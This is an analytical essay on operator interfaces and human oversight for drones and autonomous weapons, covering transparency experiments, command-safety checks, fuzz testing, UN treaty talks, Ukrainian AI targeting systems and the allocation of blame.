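*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested these layers with a simulated robot that accompanies soldiers on foot. Three groups of 15 students watched it move across a map. The first group saw only coloured icons for the state of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications. The second also saw zones where terrain, shelling or radio conditions might help or hinder the robot. The third saw all of this, plus a forecast of the robot's condition at the end of the route and an indication of which information was uncertain.

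The extra layers made little difference to what people understood. On the questions used to compare all three groups, average scores were 78%, 78% and 76%. Workload did not differ significantly, and trust rose during the experiment only in the middle group. When the researchers asked which parts of the display were useful, 12 of the 15 people with the fullest display named the basic status icons, and none named the forecasts. Boyce and colleagues thought the work was best treated as a pilot study because the groups were so small.

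In a later experiment with the same robot, each participant used every version of the display, which makes small effects easier to detect. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of this research, reports that participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better with all three layers than with the first two. They reported no extra workload. Adding uncertainty to the display brought no further benefit.

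More detail can also do harm. The same review describes experiments with RoboLeader, a program that suggested new routes to people guiding a simulated convoy. One group saw only the suggestion, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw both the reason and how old that information was, such as one hour. In the first experiment, giving a reason made people less complacent and improved their choice of route. People who also saw the information's age performed about as poorly as those given no reason, while trusting the program more.

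The researchers suspected that the age was hard to interpret. Fog reported an hour ago might have cleared or thickened. A label giving the age of the last position report would have had the same drawback in the invented valley flight, because the operator would still have had to work out what 40 seconds meant so close to a ridge.

In a second RoboLeader experiment, participants had information about both the old and new routes, and explanations no longer helped overall. People prone to complacency did worse with the explanations than others did, so a display that suits one operator may mislead another.

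It is also hard to tell how much effort explanations take. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (2016), another convoy experiment, people rated their workload slightly lower when they saw more of the program's reasoning, but physical measures of workload did not match the ratings. The effect was clearer in a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues, where showing people how accurate the sensors were helped them classify targets correctly but slowed them down and raised their workload.

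### Explanations and wrong advice

Ideally, an explanation helps an operator both accept good advice and reject bad advice. Explanations did both in an experiment reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Students commanded several kinds of unmanned vehicle in a simulator, and a program recommended a main plan and an alternative for each mission. Students chose best when the program showed all three layers of its explanation, and they took no longer to decide and reported no more workload.

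In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020), Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different display. Students again performed best with the most information, but this time they took longer to decide. The group had earlier warned in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (2017) that showing uncertainty might make a display less usable and reduce trust in it. Lower trust is not always a drawback, though, because some advice is unreliable.

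A later Australian experiment confirmed only half of the original benefit. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose the better of two vehicles for each of 200 missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel, how easily the vehicle could be detected, and conditions such as rain. A program gave them advice that was right 75% of the time, and for half of the missions it also showed how it had calculated its scores.

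| | Little explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

At these rates, the students would make about 82.5 correct decisions in 100 missions with little explanation and 86.5 with a full one, given correct advice in 75 of the missions. Almost all the improvement came from accepting good advice more often. In practice missions without the program, the students had been right about 83% of the time. Advice with little explanation therefore made them faster but apparently no more accurate, even though they had still been learning during practice.

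The full display contained the evidence needed to reject wrong advice. If the program had overlooked rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from its chart but still visible on the map. Participants had up to 25 seconds to compare the two but still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest people may not examine explanations closely enough to check the advice. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which fuller explanations made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

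About half of the participants also saw the program's advice labeled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These labels had no overall effect on accuracy. They changed how willing people were to agree with the program, but didn't make them better at telling right advice from wrong. People rejected 74% of wrong advice labeled "somewhat" confident but only 64% of wrong advice labeled "highly" confident.

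Explanations therefore help when advice is usually right and operators reject too much of it. They do little to stop operators from accepting the rare wrong answer, and a detailed explanation may make that answer more believable. The studies were all simulations, and most if not all of the participants were students. Trained crews might check advice more carefully, or they might check it less after months of good advice.

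### Plays and automation that adapts

A "playbook" interface lets the operator order a whole manoeuvre at once, much as a sports coach calls a play. It usually works as follows:

1. Before the mission, designers and operators agree on a set of plays, such as searching a route with a certain number of aircraft and ground vehicles.
2. The operator chooses a play and fills in the details, such as the route.
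3. Software selects the vehicles, plans their paths and shows the result.
4. The operator approves the plan, changes it or rejects it.

IMPACT, a Pentagon-funded project, added software that could recommend a play. Operators could request the reasons for a recommendation and change the limits the software worked within. This matters when the operator has information the software lacks, such as an intelligence report that makes one of those limits irrelevant.

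Plays reduce the time each vehicle needs from its operator, so one operator can control more vehicles. The swarm trials at Fort Campbell, which relied on prepared plans, show that the method can work outside a laboratory. But no commander attempted the same missions without plays, so the trials do not show how much plays helped. The student experiments linked to IMPACT do not show this either, because they varied how much the software explained, not whether people used plays.

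A playbook helps least in situations that no play covers, as when the Fort Campbell commander had to select simulated drones by hand. One order can also hide many smaller ones, as the Global Hawk's taxi command did, so the operator needs to see the important details of a play before approving it.

Adaptive automation reduces workload by taking over a task when the operator is overloaded or too slow to react, then handing it back when the task is finished. The software needs a reliable measure of overload, but people's own ratings of their workload disagreed with the algorithm's estimates at Fort Campbell and with the physical measures in the convoy experiment. Software that relied on the wrong measure might take tasks from an operator who was coping, or leave a struggling one without help.

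Switching a task between the operator and the software can also cause problems. Suppose the software takes over fuel monitoring when the operator's workload score passes 60. The score falls to 50, so the software hands the task back, which pushes the score above 60 again. Designers can prevent this cycle by making the software wait for a much lower score before it returns the task. Making sure that a busy operator notices each change is harder. An operator who misses one may believe the software is still monitoring the fuel when it has stopped.

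Letting operators decide when to hand a task to the automation avoids some of this confusion, but it gives them another decision to make when they are busiest. Researchers have studied adaptive automation mainly in simulators, so its effect on losses in service is unknown.

### Rejecting unsafe commands

Besides guards, which make a command harder to give, designers can add checks that test whether a command is safe at that moment. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called DATUM that inspects commands before the autopilot receives them and rejects any whose preconditions are not met.

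According to the documentation for one widely used autopilot, the emergency parachute should open only when the aircraft is above a minimum height and is not climbing, among other conditions. Earlier researchers found that the autopilot did not enforce these conditions. A check that enforced them could reject a command to open the parachute during a climb, whether it came from an adversary or from a pilot who had pressed the wrong button.

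Amorim and colleagues also describe an incident that involved no adversary. A pilot resent a drone's list of waypoints, received error messages and uploaded a second mission. The drone began the second mission, then suddenly started behaving as though it were flying the first, because it had kept instructions that the pilot assumed it had discarded. A check that rejected surplus waypoints could have prevented this.

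An attacker who takes over other software on the aircraft might be able to bypass such checks. Amorim and colleagues therefore isolated the checks and the autopilot from the aircraft's network software. They have tested this design only in simulation.

A check can fail if a sensor is wrong, as the Fire Scout's false altimeter reading showed. Comparing two independent height readings would have been safer, but the helicopter's computer would have needed a rule for handling disagreements between them.

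Strict checks can also stop a skilled pilot from doing the right thing in an emergency. A rule against cutting the fuel in flight could have prevented the engine shutdown in the Seychelles, but it would also stop a pilot from shutting down a burning engine or bringing down a runaway aircraft before it reached a town. An override solves this problem but adds a delay of a few seconds, which matters little at cruising height and could be too long just after take-off. If the checks often reject valid commands, crews may learn to use the override without thinking.

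### Searching for dangerous combinations

Designers can write checks and guards only for dangers they know about, and commands and vehicle states combine in far too many ways to examine by hand. HIFuzz automates part of the search for dangerous combinations by adapting fuzz testing, in which programmers feed software many varied inputs to see what makes it fail.

Chambers and colleagues applied it to their own drones. They combined seven flight modes, six stages of flight and seven throttle positions with different winds, boundary settings and pilot actions. This gave about 160,500 possible tests, which they narrowed down in stages:

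1. They ran 700 tests in a simulator, with software playing the part of the pilot.
2. They grouped similar results into nine clusters and chose 29 tests, favouring those with abnormal outcomes.
3. Two members of the team repeated these 29 tests in the simulator with a real hand controller, following prompts on a phone.
4. After a safety review, they took selected tests into the field to confirm that their fixes worked.

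Four reviewers judged 19 of the 29 outcomes problematic and 10 acceptable. The researchers had deliberately picked suspicious combinations, so these figures do not show how common problems were across all combinations. The outcomes were also difficult to judge. The reviewers initially agreed on only 17 of the tests and had to discuss the other 12.

The team sorted the problems into eight types, including wrong throttle positions, missing safety settings, and mode changes that the pilot did not know about. Two were new to the team. In one, a switch position on the hand controller made the drone stop responding to the controller. In the other, the autopilot did not detect that a human had intervened, and its commands conflicted with the human's.

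The switch for stopping the motors had unpredictable effects. In three tests, pressing it made one drone land immediately, as intended, and sent another back to its starting point. The third drone acted against its pilot's commands and crashed. Chambers and colleagues compare this conflict to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which an automatic system kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

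HIFuzz shows what happens if a pilot makes a particular mistake, but not how often pilots make it, because the testers were following instructions. It also takes so little effort that it can be used before anyone has an accident. The Predator B's two consoles each had a lever with three positions, so a search that included handovers would have had only nine combinations to try.

But testers have to think of including handovers, and the simulator has to behave like the real aircraft. For several months, Chambers and colleagues' drones had a fault that appeared in about one in seven real take-offs but never in the simulator.

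## When is it safe to hand control to the vehicle?

A program that rejects a pilot's command already has some authority over the pilot. Designers could extend that authority, so that a vehicle climbs away from high ground, picks its own route or fires at a target unless someone stops it. Such delegation gives a machine authority over a defined task, within stated limits and with a way to take that authority back.

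The evidence on interfaces supports two opposite conclusions about delegation. One is that the vehicle should decide more for itself, because links and interfaces fail. The other is that people should keep their authority and get better ways to use it, because delegation only moves the weak points to planning, monitoring and recall.

### The case for letting the vehicle decide

A remote operator's decision depends on the vehicle's sensors, the downlink, the display, the operator's attention, the controls and the uplink, while a vehicle that decides for itself needs only the sensors and a computer. The links are also likely to fail when they matter most, because an enemy has the most reason to jam them once the fighting starts.

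Some decisions also leave no time for a person to intervene. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Singapore objected to a proposed rule that people must be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, according to United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks in Geneva. Singapore's delegate argued that threats to an air-defence system can arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Russia's delegate went further the following week, according to United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He saw great advantages in autonomous weapons, including less of the harm that humanitarian law exists to limit, and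 wanted each state to choose its own forms of control.

Human checks can also do more harm than good, even when the operator has plenty of time. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students given a full explanation rejected 73% of a program's wrong advice but also 9% of its correct advice. Suppose operators did the same with a machine that makes 1,000 decisions and gets 95% of them right. They would stop about 37 of its 50 mistakes and block about 86 correct actions. Their checks would be worth having only if a mistaken action did more than 2.3 times as much harm as blocking a correct one. If the machine were right 99% of the time, a mistaken action would have to do more than 12 times as much harm. In practice, operators would probably reject less advice from such a reliable machine, both right and wrong.

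Even a ratio of 12 is easy to reach in many decisions about weapons. Destroying a family's car by mistake is surely more than 12 times as bad as letting one enemy truck escape. The statistical argument therefore supports handing control to the vehicle for tasks such as avoiding hillsides, where a false alarm wastes little more than fuel, but not for most attacks on ground targets.

A vehicle that controls itself can still act on false information. A Fire Scout helicopter shut down its engine in the air because of a wrong altitude reading. False satellite signals can give an on-board computer a wrong position as easily as they can put one on an operator's map, and the operator may be the only one comparing the map with the camera picture. Designers could program the vehicle to make that comparison, but a mistake in the program would affect every vehicle that used it, whereas a crew's misreading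 of a screen usually affects only one aircraft.

### The case for keeping people in authority

After delegation, someone still has to set the vehicle's limits, monitor it and recall it if necessary. Each job has its own interface and its own errors. The Global Hawk that taxied at 155 knots followed a plan that people had written and checked over several weeks, and the error in the plan was much harder to spot by the time it took effect. Monitoring leads to the problems that Bainbridge described. Recall is harder still, because it usually needs the same link whose failures were a reason for delegating.

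The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that an order to attack may be lawful when a commander gives it but unlawful by the time the weapon arrives. This could happen if the target is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which they would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

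Supporters of delegation can reply that human authority may be only nominal. After the first Patriot shooting in 2003, commanders added a human step before launch, and an officer's order at that step led to the second shooting. Israel's delegate told the Geneva talks that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it, without supervising every stage. Bangladesh's delegate warned that indirect control must not become merely remote or procedural.

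The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC's delegate said that humanitarian law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Singapore could accept much of that. The two sides still disagree about how long a judgement made beforehand stays valid. A judgement about how to keep an aircraft from hitting a mountain may stay valid for years, but one about who is on a bus perhaps for only minutes.

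### Conditions for effective oversight

The accidents and experiments suggest four conditions that a person needs in order to supervise a delegated task effectively:

1. The operator can see what the vehicle is about to do. A display of its current state is not enough, since the Global Hawk crew needed to know the taxi speed before they gave the order.
2. The operator has time to judge. This includes time to notice the problem and understand it, as well as to choose.
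3. The operator can stop the vehicle. The command has to arrive, and the vehicle has to do something safe when it does. A ground robot can halt, but an aircraft needs somewhere to fly.
4. The operator has grounds to doubt the machine. That takes a second source of information that does not share the first one's faults, and some knowledge of how the system tends to go wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a second source, the electronic query, but it seemed to confirm the computer's mistake.

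Oversight fails if any of these four conditions is missing. If each held independently in nine emergencies out of ten, all four would hold in only about two out of three. In practice, the conditions often fail together. Jamming, for example, can blank the display and block the stop command at once.

Designers can partly solve the problem of recall by making the vehicle's authority expire. For example, an armed drone might hold fire unless its permission to attack is renewed every minute. An enemy could then disarm it by jamming the link, which delegation was supposed to prevent. Permission that lasts an hour is much harder to disrupt, but it leaves operators unable to recall the drone for up to an hour. No display can remove this trade-off, so someone has to decide for each mission whether it would be worse for the drone to be disarmed or for operators to be unable to recall it.

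### A 29-second response to a 21-second emergency

Whether an operator has time to judge depends on the sum of several short delays. For example, a drone flying towards a ridge at the Predator's cruising speed of 70 knots might be about 750 metres from the last point at which it can still climb clear. It would reach that point in 21 seconds.

The table gives a rough time for each step of the operator's response and shows how much time one design change might save. All the figures are invented except the time of about seven seconds that Predator pilots took to get through the menus for switching off the autopilot.

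| Step | Seconds | Design change | Seconds after the change | Total with only this change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link delay, both ways | 2 | Ground antenna instead of satellite | 0.2 | 27.2 |
| Noticing | 5 | Distinctive sound | 2 | 26 |
| Orienting | 10 | Display of the ridge and the time left | 4 | 23 |
| Deciding | 5 | Response agreed in advance | 1 | 25 |
| Entering the command | 7 | One guarded button | 1 | 23 |

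The original response takes 29 seconds, which is eight seconds too long, and no single change saves that much. The clearer display and the button together save 12 seconds, which cuts the response to 17. Designers can also save enough time by combining either one with the sound or the agreed response. The faster link saves the least time. If designers combine it with either the display or the button, the operator is still a fifth of a second late.

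An average of 17 seconds would still not be safe enough for a valuable aircraft. If response times followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of four seconds, about one response in six would take longer than 21 seconds. The improvements may also create new risks. A single button is easier to press by mistake, and a response that crews agreed on in advance may be wrong for the ridge ahead.

Suppose the drone rounds a bend in the valley and the operator has only six seconds to respond. Even with all five changes to the interface, the operator needs 8.2 seconds. At 70 knots, each extra kilometre of warning adds almost 28 seconds, more than all five changes save together, so a terrain map that extends further ahead may help more than a better control panel. Flying higher or slower also gives the operator more time. If none of these is possible, the vehicle has to climb by itself and let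 the operator cancel the climb afterwards, or the crew should not fly it through that valley. Bainbridge reached much the same conclusion about industrial plants.

The same calculation applies to a veto over weapons. The most automated planning aid in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. An operator who needed 29 seconds would have one second to spare. But if two aircraft announced attacks at the same time, the second veto would arrive after about 56 seconds, because 27 of the 29 seconds are the operator's own work, which must be repeated for the second aircraft. A fighter pilot who commands several Collaborative Combat Aircraft could face this problem while also flying and fighting.

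A shortage of time does not by itself justify delegation. The decision also depends on how the consequences of the vehicle acting wrongly compare with those of nobody acting. The arrangements in the last column below follow from that comparison, and a commander could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Task | If the vehicle acts wrongly | If nobody acts in time | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
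| Climbing away from a ridge | Wasted fuel, a lost view of the target | A lost aircraft | The vehicle acts and the operator can cancel |
| Returning home after losing the link | An abandoned mission, or a crash if the plan is out of date | A lost aircraft | The vehicle acts on a plan that the crew keeps current |
| Shooting down incoming drones | A friendly aircraft shot down | Deaths on the ground | The vehicle acts within a small area for a short time, and a person can switch it off |
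| Attacking a vehicle on a road | Dead civilians | An escaped target | A person approves each attack |

Air defence is the hardest case because both mistakes can kill. More time would not always help. The Patriot crew had about a minute before they fired on the Tornado, twice as long as the drone operator needs here, but they had no reliable reason to doubt what the screen showed.

### What the policy texts ask for

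Puscas, writing for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats the interface as one part of a wider system of control. Commanders can limit the weapon itself (for instance, the types of target it may attack), limit where it operates, and have someone supervise it during use. The interface matters most for supervision, because it lets the supervisor intervene when the other limits fail or events don't go as planned. Puscas says it works only if it is easy to use and the operator has had enough training. She considers displays that explain an AI's reasoning useful, but warns that their complexity can weaken human control. The RoboLeader experiments, where too much explanation made people perform worse, support that warning.

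Puscas's study has no legal force. The main American policy, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last reissued in 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Their interfaces must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. According to The Cipher Brief's summary, one category of weapons may select and attack targets under an operator's supervision when time is short, mainly to defend bases and vehicles against mass attacks. The operator must be able to stop such a weapon before it does unacceptable damage. This is close to a time limit, since a weapon would fail if it could do such damage in 21 seconds and its operator needed 29 to stop it.

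The 2023 wording may no longer be current. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report from that month. The deadline fell in early September.

American targeting doctrine has already moved towards delegating control to AI. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an English version of the Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised the doctrine in April without announcing it. The new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements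 are compatible because the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing present practice, but neither specifies which decisions are critical. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide any.

At the Geneva talks in September 2026, Britain's delegate said that human judgement about how to apply the law matters most, and that armed forces put this judgement into practice through controls on the weapon and on how and where they use it. She argued that focusing too narrowly on one moment could mean overlooking controls at other stages of the weapon's life. The accident record supports her on this point, since the Global Hawk's error arose during planning and Patriot's crews had learned during their training to trust the system. But controls at several stages help only if someone checks that each one works. Otherwise, a planner may rely on the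 operator to catch mistakes that the operator assumes the planner has already caught.

The UN texts deal with interfaces most directly. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) is a draft that the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems was discussing in December 2025. The table compares it with the four conditions.

| Condition | What the draft asked for | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what the vehicle intends | "Understandable human-machine interfaces" | Whether the operator must see the next action before it happens |
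| Time to judge | Limits on duration, area, types of target and number of attacks | How long the operator has before each attack |
| Ability to stop it | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon disables itself | Whether a person must always be able to stop it |
| Grounds to doubt it | Realistic testing, training in the weapon's limitations, and measures against automation bias | What counts as an adequate second source of information |

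These gaps are partly deliberate. The ICRC's delegate pointed out that the later draft measures set no exact thresholds because the details will vary from one weapon to another. A fixed minimum of 30 seconds, for example, would be impossible in missile defence and much too short for an attack on a building. A rule could instead require states to measure how long trained operators take and compare that time with the time available. Such a rule would suit both cases and be fairly easy to test.

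A later draft, from July 2026, also called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC considered adequate predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. It dropped all four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch blames the cuts on a few states, including Russia and the United States.

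If designers need not meet these requirements, a weapon may be unpredictable, and its operator will not know when to check more closely for mistakes. The report did keep a partly overlapping requirement, that people can understand the weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances. However, a commander may understand a weapon's average performance without being able to tell whether it is wrong at a given moment.

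The report also kept a requirement for "control and human judgment". Several states had preferred this word order to "human judgement and control", which Israel thought might imply that someone must supervise the weapon continuously. Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye said, in another United Nations transcript, that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct control and that it took the text to allow a weapon to act on its own within limits a person had authorised. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from earlier that week, had asked delegates to ensure that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission limits. These positions are compatible, since a drone can choose a route within an area that only its commander may enlarge.

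The report defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do without an operator's intervention. The lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this definition could cover a loose network in which different sensors and computers supply targets to a weapon from one moment to the next. An operator in such a network may find it hard to know which sensor to doubt. The emphasis on capability is also useful when studying interfaces. A Patriot battery can fire by itself in one mode and needs approval in another, so human control may depend on a setting that its crew can misread or forget.

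The report is not binding, and governments have not decided whether anything based on it will be. At a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to draw up an instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend a binding agreement, but the conference did not commit to one. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to a UN resolution in October in which 163 states called for negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that the convention works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Over the next two years, detailed interface requirements are therefore more likely to come from national procurement rules than from a treaty.

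### Is approval still meaningful in Ukraine?

Ukraine has strong reasons to hand control to its vehicles. Its drone crews come under attack, and The Cipher Brief reports that frontline units are typically at 50–60% of their authorised strength and that a wounded soldier may wait one to three days for evacuation. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov's ultimate goal is full drone autonomy.

Protecting soldiers does not always require autonomy, however. In late 2025, Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days while operators controlled them from safe locations. The robots needed reloading every 48 hours. If an army mainly wants to move people out of danger, a control link with longer range and better reliability may be enough, without giving the machine authority to fire.

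Most Ukrainian systems still have an operator who approves or supervises attacks. Software more often steers a drone through jamming, avoids collisions or guides it over the last stretch to a target that a person has chosen. In that last use, the operator loses control when the software takes over. A drone flying its final 500 metres by itself at 100 km/h would take 18 seconds, so an operator who needs 29 seconds to respond could not call off the attack even over a perfect link. The operator's approval is still meaningful if the target is a tank in an open field, but much less so if people might walk into view in those 18 seconds.

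The best-known example of high tempo is Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system that analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy targets a week. It does not fire weapons; people confirm the targets and decide how to use scarce ammunition. The Cipher Brief's article discusses when such confirmation stops being a real check because exhausted analysts approve recommendations they have no real chance to examine. According to the article, this has already happened elsewhere, including in Gaza.

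With enough analysts, meaningful approval of 12,000 targets a week is possible on average. One analyst working 40 hours a week would have 12 seconds for each target, which is hardly enough to look at the picture. Ten analysts would have two minutes per target. Keeping 30% of their time free would require about 14 analysts, which an army at war could find. However, targets do not arrive evenly, and a major attack could bring a day's worth in an hour.

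How analysts use their two minutes matters more than the number of targets. An army could test this by mixing known false targets into the stream and counting how many the analysts reject. If they approved nearly all the false targets, a commander could conclude that the approval step was not catching mistakes, however many people performed it. If rejections fell only during busy periods, the army would need more analysts at those times or fewer recommendations. Ukrainian officials say that Avengers filters information and does not replace human judgement, but without such results outsiders cannot tell how well that works.

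Ukraine has delegated more with Octopus, an interceptor drone designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each strike. The case for this is strong because a mass attack leaves seconds for each interception, every missed drone may kill someone, and the intended targets have nobody on board. They are also the kind of target the ICRC would allow. The article argues that waiting for approval could cause more casualties than supervised automatic fire, which is plausible, but it gives no measurements for either approach.

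The main danger is that an interceptor mistakes something else for a Russian drone, as Patriot mistook the Tornado for a missile. Losing a Ukrainian drone this way would usually be acceptable, but losing a crewed aircraft would not. Safety therefore depends on people keeping crewed aircraft out of the area, or switching the interceptors off when that is impossible. They make these decisions minutes or hours ahead, when they have time to think. The case for delegating control is therefore stronger for Octopus than it would be for Avengers if that system were connected directly to weapons, because Avengers picks out ground targets that may have people in or near them.

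### Who takes the blame?

When delegation goes wrong, investigators tend to start with the nearest person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, an operator who had little real control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that built or bought it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where confusing instruments and automation contributed to the operators' mistakes.

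Among the military cases, the second Patriot shooting fits the idea best. The officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand had some control, since he gave the order, but other people had chosen to leave the batteries in automatic mode.

The Nogales crash fits Elish's idea less well, because the pilot skipped a checklist that would have prevented it. The idea should not excuse every operator who works with a poor interface. An investigator can judge operators more fairly by using the four conditions, which are whether the operator could see what was about to happen, had time to respond, could stop it, and had reason to doubt what the screen showed. It makes little sense to blame an operator for being slow if they needed 29 seconds and had 21.

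Some governments want human control partly so that someone can be held responsible. At the Geneva talks, Panama's delegate argued that control matters for deciding who is legally liable if an autonomous weapon commits a violation. This is a good reason to keep people in charge, but it can also create a crumple zone, because a state could meet a demand for accountability by seating a junior operator in front of a stop button that nobody could press in time. The UN draft of December 2025 partly guarded against this. It stated that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and listed understandable interfaces, instructions and training among the things states should provide to promote human responsibility.

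Spreading responsibility over the weapon's whole life, as Britain's approach implies, risks letting designers, buyers, planners and commanders blame one another because each made only a small contribution. The Cipher Brief recommends that armed forces state in writing, for each type of mission, whether people are in, on or out of the loop, why, and what trade-offs they are accepting in speed, survivability and the risk of escalation. The same document could record the operator's measured response time, the machine's known errors, and the name of whoever accepted them. If an officer then approved a procedure that takes 29 seconds for an emergency that allows only 21, an investigator could find that decision as easily as the operator's last command.
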